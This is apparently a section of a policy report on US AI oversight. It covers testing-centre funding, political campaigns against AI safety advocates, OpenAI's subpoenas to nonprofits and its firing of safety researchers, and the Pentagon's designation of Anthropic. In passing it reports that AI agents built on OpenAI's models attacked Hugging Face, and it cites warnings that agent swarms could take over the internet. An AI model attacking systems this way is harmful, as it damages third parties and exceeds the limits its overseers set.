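The British government also wants help from the companies it tests. In February 2025, on the day it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, it announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The institute has much more expertise than CAISI because it has more money, but Britain still depends on the companies.

### Which remedies would help

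More funding would help CAISSI most, because it has so little. A fee on AI developers could provide the money without burdening taxpayers, and American bank regulators already get part of their funding from similar fees, but an agency can become reluctant to upset the firms that pay for it. An annual grant from Congress would avoid that problem, but the industry can lobby to cut it. Funding fixed for several years would be safer than either. Wei and colleagues also recommend public computing facilities and research grants that do not depend on industry, so that officials can consult independent experts.

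A legal right of access would address the weakness that Britain has not fixed. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself, with access to source code if necessary. American companies could reasonably object that more copies of secret information give spies more chances to steal it. Inspectors could reduce this risk by testing models on the company's own premises. They would still need to know what to ask for, so a right of access is of little use without skilled staff.

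Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an independent industry body like FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body could pay better salaries than the government and act faster. But AI companies would fund it and supply most of its experts, so they could control it from the start unless a government agency supervised it closely, as the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA.

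Limits on changing jobs are harder to design. A long ban on joining AI companies after government service would deter the people a testing centre most needs, because many of them expect to spend most of their careers in the industry. A ban on hiring from companies would be worse, because few people outside them have worked on the most capable models. It would make more sense to let someone like Burns take the job but require them to sell any shares in their old employer and stay out of decisions about its models. For people leaving government, a ban of a year or two on lobbying former colleagues would deter fewer recruits than a ban on taking industry jobs.

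None of these measures would have kept CAISSI publishing. Congress could address this by requiring the centre to release its findings within a set period, with dangerous technical details removed, and by giving its director a fixed term. The president might still find ways around such a law, and some companies might share less if they knew the results would become public. A legal right of access would greatly reduce the second problem.

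## Campaigns to discredit safety advocates

Officials who cannot test an AI model themselves have to decide whose account of it to believe. Anyone who wants them to ignore a warning can dispute the warning or attack the people who gave it. Attacking the people is often easier because it takes no knowledge of AI, and it also casts doubt on their later warnings.

Campaigns to discredit safety advocates usually start by giving a varied group one name. Computer scientists who want testing, activists who want a halt and companies that want a national standard are all called "doomers", and critics can then present the most extreme of them as typical. Accusing advocates of a hidden motive, such as money or a wish for control, lets listeners dismiss their arguments without answering them. Claiming that they have links to a foreign enemy makes agreeing with them look disloyal.

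The name does the most damage once officials use it. A primary opponent can then run an advertisement accusing a Republican who sponsors a testing bill of siding with the president's enemies. The legislator may drop the bill even if they think the accusation is silly.

### Criticism that is fair

Much criticism of safety advocates is not part of a campaign to discredit them. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction, Fortune (2026) complained that the message was aimed mostly at other researchers and did not say what anyone else should do, which is a reasonable complaint about such a widely read warning. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) took the warnings seriously but called them vague and impossible to validate.

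Questions about money can be fair too. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that Humans First, a group that recruits conservatives to the cause of AI safety, had early help from effective altruists, and that some of Trump's allies wondered whether it was a front for rich donors. A group that presents itself as a grassroots movement should expect that question. But a group's funding doesn't show whether an AI model is dangerous, and critics move from fair questions to discrediting when they treat a donor's name as a refutation of the group's arguments.

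### How "doomer" became an official word

In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen wrote that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers", using a word that people had applied for years to pessimists about oil and the climate. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October listed "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the names of a decades-long campaign to demoralise society about technology. Unlike the June essay, which attributed a financial motive to the experts, the manifesto described its enemies as bad ideas rather than bad people.

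The second Trump administration was hostile to safety rules from the start. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned against "hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. (Its author is engaged to an Anthropic employee and says so.)

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying on X to an essay by the company's co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that California's SB 53, which the company had supported, exempted small developers.

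A few weeks later, Sacks extended the charge from one company to a movement. Fortune (2025) reported a post in which he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by billionaires, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Sacks relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a few donors. Those donors pay for much of AI safety advocacy, but that doesn't show that the groups they fund created the public's distrust. People also had their own reasons to dislike AI, such as its effects on their jobs and electricity bills.

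### September 2026

The campaign became much louder after two months of bad news for the industry. In July, AI agents built on OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In early September, OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, said that AI was entering a frightening phase. On 8 September, Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

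Two senior safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon that night. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at over 10 per cent and added that the company had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligent system. Samuel Marks wrote that employees tended to be more worried the more senior they were. By the next day the resignation post had more than 115 million views.

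*The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that the hosts of "All-In", the technology podcast that Sacks co-hosts, spent much of their next episode presenting the uproar as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development, in which he warned that in six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

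Trump answered on Monday 14 September with a series of posts. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press story. The same day, he insisted he was not playing down the risk, according to ABC7 New York's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026).

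Trump also called Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at the podcast's annual conference and put the call on speaker. Trump told the audience that resistance to AI helped people who did not want AI to succeed, and that these could be "political people" or China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports that Huang agreed with Trump, and that Nvidia's shares fell 3.4 per cent that day as investors worried about a slowdown.

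By Tuesday the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism, a movement founded by Oxford philosophers around 2009, urges people to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can with their money and time. It first focused on causes such as malaria, but many members came to see advanced AI as a threat to humanity and have funded AI safety work or taken jobs at AI companies.

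Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). David Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, the Washington Examiner reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Semafor's *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

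The following week, a memo against effective altruism began circulating in the White House, written by a Trump political adviser who did not work there. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families" (some effective altruists work on the welfare of farmed shrimp) and "possible machine minds over Americans". The memo names Amodei among the people who built the movement. It also mentions abortion, veganism and Bankman-Fried, without directly tying any of them to Amodei or to one another. This leaves readers to infer a connection without the author making a claim that anyone could disprove.

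Amodei has said he is not an effective altruist. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. These denials are true but incomplete. Time found close ties between the movement and Anthropic's early staff and funders, and Daniela Amodei's husband used to run a philanthropy that paid for AI safety work. Dislike of the movement extends beyond Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

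### Two motives that cannot both be true

Trump and Sacks gave contradictory explanations for the warnings. Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking regulation because it would profit from it. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If strict regulation would bankrupt the companies, they are unlikely to be seeking it for profit. Both explanations could hold if the companies wanted mild rules but would unexpectedly get harsh ones, but neither man said that. The contradiction did them little harm, since both explanations led listeners to conclude that they could ignore the warnings.

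Coxon's shareholdings provide some evidence about his motive. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value (Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026)). He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and a slowdown would probably have lowered their value.

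The Daily Wire found it suspicious that "this random guy" had appeared "out of nowhere". Coxon's post had 115 million views, which is enough to get him onto television without a conspiracy. He may well have told friends and journalists about the post beforehand, as people often do when they resign in protest, but that would not make his account of his colleagues' fears false.

Huang was more careful than Trump. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he praised Coxon's "great courage", said that companies should take whistleblowers seriously, and called predictions of the end of the world "not grounded in science". The last remark criticizes a claim, so advocates can answer it. The week before, though, Huang had suggested that alarm about AI and cybersecurity was good for the security business. This argument about motive applies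 at least as well to Huang, whose company sells most of the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold.

### Who started each message

Founders and investors used several of these messages before Trump did.

| Message | Early prominent user | Officials who used it | Evidence that a founder prompted them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety experts are paid "doomers" | Andreessen, June 2023 | Sacks, autumn 2025 | Sacks was himself a technology investor |
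| Companies want safety rules in order to crush rivals | Andreessen, June 2023 | Vance, February 2025; Sacks, October 2025 | None public |
| The September warnings were orchestrated | "All-In" hosts, about 11 September 2026 | Trump, 14 September | Timing and access only |
| AI risk is a "hoax" | Trump, 14 September 2026 | Trump | None; he has long said the same of climate change |
| Effective altruism is un-American | Defense Department, September 2026 | Michael | None; the Pentagon had its own quarrel with Anthropic |
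| Slowing down helps China | Many people, for years | Trump, May and September 2026 | Sacks's reported call in May |

The third row is the most suggestive. The hosts described the warnings as a coordinated campaign. Three days later, the president posted about a conspiracy against AI and told the hosts' conference by telephone that the fears were a hoax. He had plenty of opportunity to pick up the idea from them. Sacks still had direct access to Trump and, as Basu notes, co-chairs the president's science council, whose members include Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and a second "All-In" host, David Friedberg. But nobody has produced a message or a witness showing that any of them asked Trump to make these statements. A White House spokesperson, Kush Desai, said that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that his open line to technology leaders has widened America's lead.

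Trump readily calls things hoaxes without prompting. Scribner notes that he likened AI fears to "Russiagate" and his impeachments, and the Associated Press reports that he compared people asking for guardrails with those who warn about the climate. He also had his own reasons to be annoyed, because technology shares were falling weeks before the midterm elections and communities were refusing the data centres he wanted. It is therefore possible but not established that founders prompted the hoax claim, though Huang is documented as agreeing with it.

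The richest founders were divided. Musk had spent more than anyone to elect Trump, and an unnamed source told the Associated Press that Altman had met the president privately the week before. Both endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, but Trump called it a hoax. Huang and the podcast hosts probably won because Trump already agreed with them. Wealth and access don't easily explain why they beat the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX.

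### Paid messages

Some of the campaign against AI safety advocacy is paid for, although how much is uncertain. The most open part is ordinary advertising, which is unobjectionable in itself. In November 2025, Build American AI, the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national AI policy.

The Leading the Future network has also paid social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat, according to *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*. This can count as documented too, because a Leading the Future spokesperson defended the campaign on the record: "Dark money doomer groups have spent millions spreading misinformation." The criticism of dark money is odd because Build American AI does not have to name its donors either. Paying people to argue that Chinese AI is dangerous is not obviously wrong, and many security experts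 hold that view without being paid. But viewers may mistake a paid opinion for a sincere one, and American rules on disclosing payment are much looser for political messages than for product endorsements.

In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported a larger and less open operation. It identified over 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid, over more than a year, to share articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers". Model Republic's parent, the Midas Project, campaigns against OpenAI and its allies, which is a reason to check how the report identified the influencers.

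The investigation traced the influencers' shortened links, which usually passed through a tracking address, mycreator.studio, before reaching the article. The tracking code recorded which influencer had sent the reader, and many of the final addresses listed the traffic source as "urban_legend". WIRED had earlier reported that Urban Legend, a marketing company, pays influencers for each click or sign-up, and an archived copy of the company's standard terms from 2023 described the same arrangement. Model Republic found over 8,000 posts that used the tracking address, most of them unrelated to AI, and at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

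The evidence is strong that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, fairly strong that it paid the influencers, and much weaker about who its clients were. One post carried an advertising label and mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the senior policy adviser of Innovation Council Action, which promised $100 million to support Trump's AI agenda. Several served Nvidia's interest in selling chips to China, but that doesn't show that Nvidia paid for them. One of the most common themes was that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "woke", a message that a network funded by OpenAI's president would be unlikely to pay for. Urban Legend probably had several clients with different aims.

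Schachtel's work also reached the government, though no payment has been proven. When Sacks attacked Humans First, he shared an article by Schachtel about effective altruists "infiltrating" the conservative movement. A reader who saw the same argument from a dozen influencers, a news site and a presidential adviser might reasonably think that many people had reached it independently.

Two other accusations are more serious but have much less evidence. Both appear in Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections*, a campaign page that asks politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money. The page repeats an allegation that the network ran a fake X account, "Jonathan Doomer", which posed as an activist and called for political violence. It also alleges that the network funds Acutus, a news site whose reporters are AI programs, but the headline of the article it links to says only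 that the super PAC "appears to be using" the site. Leading the Future has said in general that its tactics are legal. Records of who registered the account and who paid for the site would settle both allegations.

The same page attributes the super PAC to "ChatGPT & Palantir", although the money came from individuals such as Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Here the industry's critics also give a varied group one label, by treating a few rich donors as whole companies.

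### Tobacco and climate

Older industries have used these methods for decades. In the 1950s, American cigarette companies hired a public relations firm and set up a research committee to make the link between smoking and cancer seem unsettled. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for half a century.

In climate politics, opponents of regulation also attacked the people warning about global warming. In 2012 the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, put up a billboard in Chicago that linked belief in global warming to the Unabomber, a terrorist who killed three people. It took the billboard down within a day and lost donors over it. Republicans who accepted the science risked losing their primaries. Representative Bob Inglis of South Carolina, who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his by a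 wide margin in 2010, though his vote for the bank bailout also hurt him.

The AI case differs from those of tobacco and oil in two ways. First, cigarette makers and oil companies knew more about the danger than they admitted, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn about their own products in public. Their agreement with the critics makes it hard to claim that experts are divided between industry and its critics, which may be why the attacks focus so heavily on motives. (Coxon did say that executives sound more frightened in private than in the press, which would be a small similarity to tobacco.) Second, the feared AI catastrophe has not happened, so there are no deaths to count as doctors counted those from lung cancer. Doubting that AI will cause human extinction is therefore far more defensible than denying in 1970 that smoking caused cancer.

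### Whether the campaign worked

Public fear of AI did not clearly fall. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and writes that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began. A single poll cannot show whether it grew. Pollsters would need to have asked the same question before and after 14 September, with separate results for Republicans, who were the most likely to listen to Trump. Even then, the campaign's effect would be hard to isolate, because the resignation, the essay and the attack on Hugging Face would have been raising fear of AI at about the same time.

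Republican politicians are a slightly better test of whether the attacks deter people, because many of them had taken positions beforehand. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported that more than 60 of Trump's allies asked for compulsory testing in a letter in May, which put them openly at odds with the White House. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) reported that state lawmakers from both parties were regulating AI in June despite the warning. Sacks had been using the "doomer" label for months by then, so it had not scared these Republicans into silence. In September, senators were still negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. There is no sign yet of a prominent Republican giving up a safety bill because of the attacks on effective altruism, but fear of being associated with the movement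 would mostly keep bills from being introduced at all.

Fifteen days after calling AI fears a hoax, Trump signed the Accord, under which companies including Anthropic made voluntary safety commitments. The attacks may have failed, so that he had to appear to act, or they may always have been aimed only at binding rules and a slowdown, neither of which the Accord contained. The second explanation fits his conduct in June, when he also signed a voluntary measure after rejecting it, but both could be true.

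Basu reports that people inside the AI companies fear that warning about catastrophe will gradually come to mark someone as an opponent of Trump. Some of this had happened before September. Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president, White House officials advised against it, and one later explained to Curi and Caputo that "Dario's a little too weird". By then, Anthropic's leaders had been distancing themselves from effective altruism for at least a year. Bankman-Fried's fraud had given them a good reason to do so long before the Pentagon took an interest in the movement.

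## Legal and contractual pressure on critics

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify, and a safety advocate who receives one cannot ignore it. In an American lawsuit, each side's lawyers can send subpoenas to people and groups outside the case without first asking a judge. A rich company in a lawsuit can therefore put a serious burden on a small group without suing the group or proving that it did anything wrong.

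### How a group can lose without a judgment

Lawyers' bills are the most obvious cost. Staff also have to search years of emails and texts when they could be talking to legislators. Those messages may identify whistleblowers, journalists and congressional aides who spoke in confidence. Such people will say less if the company might read it. Insurers may decide the group is too risky to cover, and donors who value their privacy may give elsewhere.

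Suppose a non-profit has three employees, an annual budget of $450,000 and $60,000 in reserve. A company demands everything the group has written about a bill, a total of 60,000 messages, and the group's lawyer charges $500 an hour. (These figures are illustrative.) A letter of objection takes the lawyer 15 hours, and a court fight over it takes another 100. To comply in full, the group would need $72,000 for reviewers, who are paid $60 an hour and read 50 messages an hour, plus $8,000 for software and 60 hours of the lawyer's time.

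| Response | Cost | Share of annual budget | Staff time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written objection, and the company gives up | $7,500 | 1.7% | 40 hours |
| Written objection, then a court fight | $57,500 | 12.8% | 150 hours |
| Full search | $110,000 | 24.4% | 360 hours |

When the subpoena arrives, the group does not know which of these responses it will have to pay for. The court fight would use up almost all its reserve, and the full search would cost nearly twice the reserve. A company with $13 billion in annual revenue takes in $57,500 in less than two and a half minutes. If a donor who gives $100,000 a year left for fear of being exposed, even the cheapest response would cost the group almost as much as a full search.

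Anyone thinking of criticising the company has to consider the risk of a similar legal bill, so a few subpoenas could discourage many critics who never receive one.

### The OpenAI subpoenas

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and was an early donor. He sued the company in 2024 over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion offer to buy it. OpenAI (2025) called the offer a "fake takeover bid" in its counterclaims that April. Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025) reports that the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled in August that the counterclaims could go ahead. OpenAI then had a legitimate legal reason to look for evidence that Musk was organising attacks on it.

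OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven of its non-profit critics, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). They included Encode, The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Ekō, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Most had publicly opposed or questioned OpenAI's restructuring.

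Encode, which had three full-time employees, was campaigning for California's SB 53 and had filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. In August, while legislators were still debating the bill, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, at dinner time with a subpoena addressed to him personally. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers and that this one had called ahead.

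Kwon posted the list of demands, and Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *OpenAI #15* in his newsletter, thezvi. Mowshowitz is a fierce critic of OpenAI, but the list is in the company's own words.

| Request to Encode | Subject | Limited to links with Musk or other named parties? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Musk's role in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | Coordination or contact with Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg | Yes |
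| 4 | Direct or indirect gifts from Musk | Yes |
| 5 | All of Encode's funders, with dates and amounts | No |
| 6 | OpenAI's governance and structure | No |
| 7 | SB 53 and its potential effect on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Musk's role in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | Any bid to buy OpenAI | No, though the only bid it named was Musk's |

The Midas Project received similar demands, except that OpenAI did not ask it about SB 53. Its founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, told Field that the group had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. OpenAI wanted the names of all its funders and every document it had about the company's governance. The group had helped produce a 50-page report on OpenAI that drew on confidential conversations with former employees, so full compliance would have revealed to OpenAI which former employees had talked.

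#### OpenAI's explanation and the denials

Kwon said that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk, that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI attorney Ann O'Leary told reporters that the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them".

Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to anyone there. Johnston also denied any contact with Musk or funding from him. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* quotes him pointing out that The Midas Project had said Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". The San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena even though it had met OpenAI's representatives months earlier and told them it had no relationship with Musk.

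OpenAI's suspicion had some basis. An article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC says that Encode received money from the Future of Life Institute, which Musk advises. Musk also gave the institute $10 million in 2015. But an old gift to the institute and its later grant to Encode are very weak evidence that Musk was directing a campaign in 2025.

#### Relevance and breadth

Whatever OpenAI's motive, its requests about Musk were relevant to the counterclaims, although some were broad. Request 5 is harder to defend. OpenAI did not need the names of all the other donors to find out whether Musk had given money through an intermediary, because request 4 already covered indirect gifts.

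Requests 6 and 7 are the worst. OpenAI knows how it is governed, so request 6 could mainly reveal what its critics were saying and to whom. Request 7 covered all of Encode's communications about a bill that would regulate OpenAI, whether or not they mentioned Musk. Kwon defended the word "all" as standard language that lawyers on both sides negotiate down. Lawyers do often ask for too much at first, but even a much narrower request 7 would have let OpenAI read correspondence between the bill's supporters and legislators.

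Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned against its restructuring, argued that subpoenas to groups that file such briefs are highly unusual. He noted that Encode's brief included information about its funding, and that three of the other recipients had filed no brief. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the approach might suit lawsuits between powerful parties but was "really oppressive" when used against non-profits.

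#### Motive

Calvin and Johnston allege that OpenAI meant to intimidate them. The timing supports this, because California's legislature was considering SB 53 and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve the restructuring. The choice of subjects also supports it, because OpenAI reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed a year earlier, and about another bill that might have blocked the restructuring.

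The subpoenas have other possible explanations. Musk was a determined opponent with enormous resources, and executives under that much attack may suspect his involvement everywhere. The journalist Timothy Lee, who said he had never heard of a company behaving like this in 20 years of covering such cases, thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon could have said so and apologised, but he called the subpoenas routine. Public evidence shows that the demands were broad. Kwon's response makes OpenAI responsible for that tactic, but it does not prove what the company intended in August, and the intent to intimidate remains an allegation.

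#### What happened to the demands

Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reports that in late August a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI, for the time being, from further discovery (the exchange of evidence before a trial) on Musk's offer and any part Meta had played in it. The court had earlier allowed such requests but said it was reconsidering, "having seen the scope" of what OpenAI was seeking. Meta had also objected that the demands on it were "overly burdensome", according to Fortune (2025). The Future of Life Institute still received a subpoena on 2 October, although its president had already received one in August.

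Encode never had to fight the subpoena in court. Under federal rules, the recipient of a document subpoena can object in writing, and the other side must then ask a judge to order compliance. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Encode objected and handed over nothing, and that OpenAI did not reply. Kwon later said that discovery had closed. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin thought had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston also avoided producing most of what OpenAI wanted, but every insurer he approached refused to cover The Midas Project, at least one explicitly because of the dispute.

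Newsom signed SB 53 that September despite the subpoenas. Calvin had waited until then to tell the full story so that it would not distract from the bill. When he told it, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that speaking up might put his own career at risk. Both attorneys general approved OpenAI's restructuring in October, with conditions. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 a jury decided Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims. Musk promised to appeal, according to PBS.

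The campaign failed to silence its recipients, since Encode and The Midas Project both became better known and kept criticising OpenAI. But any groups that decided not to speak would have gone unnoticed, and nobody has surveyed them.

OpenAI is also becoming a funder of non-profits. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that the company's non-profit parent gave $40.5 million to more than 200 organisations in December 2025. PICO California, which belonged to a coalition critical of the restructuring, received $450,000 with no special limits on its advocacy and said it would stay in the coalition. That counts against the grants being bribes, though a group hoping for a second grant may still soften its criticism.

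### Contracts and dismissals

A company has more power over its employees than over outside critics because it can use contracts to restrict what they say. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. After journalists revealed the terms that May, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from the agreements. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares, but the threat of losing them could still discourage people from speaking.

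In the more recent dispute, OpenAI dismissed the researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said on 9 October 2026 that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", but did not say what information it meant. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

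The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that talking to METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, was his job, and that OpenAI had objected to how he did it. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced models could still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

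*Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. This helps OpenAI somewhat, because people who leak secrets use disappearing messages, but so do many people who value privacy. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

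Both sides could be partly right. A researcher can break an information rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against someone who causes it trouble. It would help to know what the three shared, and whether OpenAI has dismissed people for similar breaches unrelated to safety. The House Democrats asked about what the three shared, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November. As members of the minority they could not compel a response, but their party will control House committees and their subpoenas from January 2027.

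SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to particular people inside the company, but it doesn't protect them when they talk to a private group such as METR or Redwood. If employees become afraid to talk to such groups, officials who rely on the groups for independent facts about models will also get less information.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

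The US government has stronger tools than any company, and in 2026 it used one against Anthropic, a frontier AI firm. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage or spy on military systems, and it can shut a company out of defence work.

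The government had a reasonable point about the contract. Elected leaders, subject to law, should decide how the armed forces operate, and a commander would not want a supplier to be able to veto missions. That is a reason to buy from someone else, but it doesn't explain why an American company that wants to limit its own sales should be classed with possible saboteurs.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Other AI developers can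 also change their models, so the same reasoning might apply to any of them that came into conflict with the government. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

There is no public evidence that Altman, Musk or any other competitor asked for the designation, and Altman publicly opposed it. Rival founders did stand to gain from it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement, and its president was a major donor to Trump's super PAC. Musk's xAI also sells to the military. But under Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, benefiting from a decision doesn't count as causing it, and the contract dispute is enough to explain the designation without a rival's involvement.

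The government punished Anthropic even though the company had money, lobbyists and a product the Pentagon was already using. This fits poorly with a simple story in which rich AI companies control the government. The Pentagon could do this because it had other suppliers, and the availability of alternatives is the main weakness of structural power. The outcome was still bad for safety advocacy because the dispute was over contract terms that limited dangerous uses of AI, and other companies now have a reason not to ask for such limits.

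### Possible investigations of safety groups

Anthropic could pay for lawyers in two courts. A small non-profit would have a much harder time defending itself against a tax audit, a congressional subpoena or a criminal investigation, and officials' attacks on effective altruism make such a step easier to imagine. No tax or criminal investigation of an American AI safety group is publicly known, but tax audits are confidential, so one could be under way.

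The closest Congress came to an inquiry was a November 2024 letter in which Senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit, should have registered as a foreign agent because of its work on American AI policy. No prosecution is known to have followed. State investigators have shown more interest in AI companies than in their critics. In August 2026, for example, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of deceptive trade practices.

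Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors the press, came under both private and official pressure after it reported in November 2023 that advertisements on Musk's social network X had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. X sued, and the Republican attorneys general of Texas and Missouri opened investigations. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents. A federal judge blocked that demand in August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. By then Media Matters had laid off staff and, according to The New York Times, run up about $15 million in legal fees. Nobody has shown that Musk asked for the official investigations, and officials who disliked Media Matters had their own reasons to investigate.

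### Legal protections for advocates

The most useful recent precedent is *NRA v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2024. The National Rifle Association accused a New York financial regulator, Maria Vullo, of pressing insurers to stop doing business with it because of its views on guns. The Court held that officials may criticise a group as harshly as they like but may not coerce others into punishing or suppressing its speech. A White House official who threatened a bank or a foundation for dealing with AI safety groups would therefore be breaking the law, but one who only called those groups un-American would not.

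The decision would not help The Midas Project with its insurers, because OpenAI is a private company and the First Amendment restrains only the government. It also offers little prospect of compensation. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

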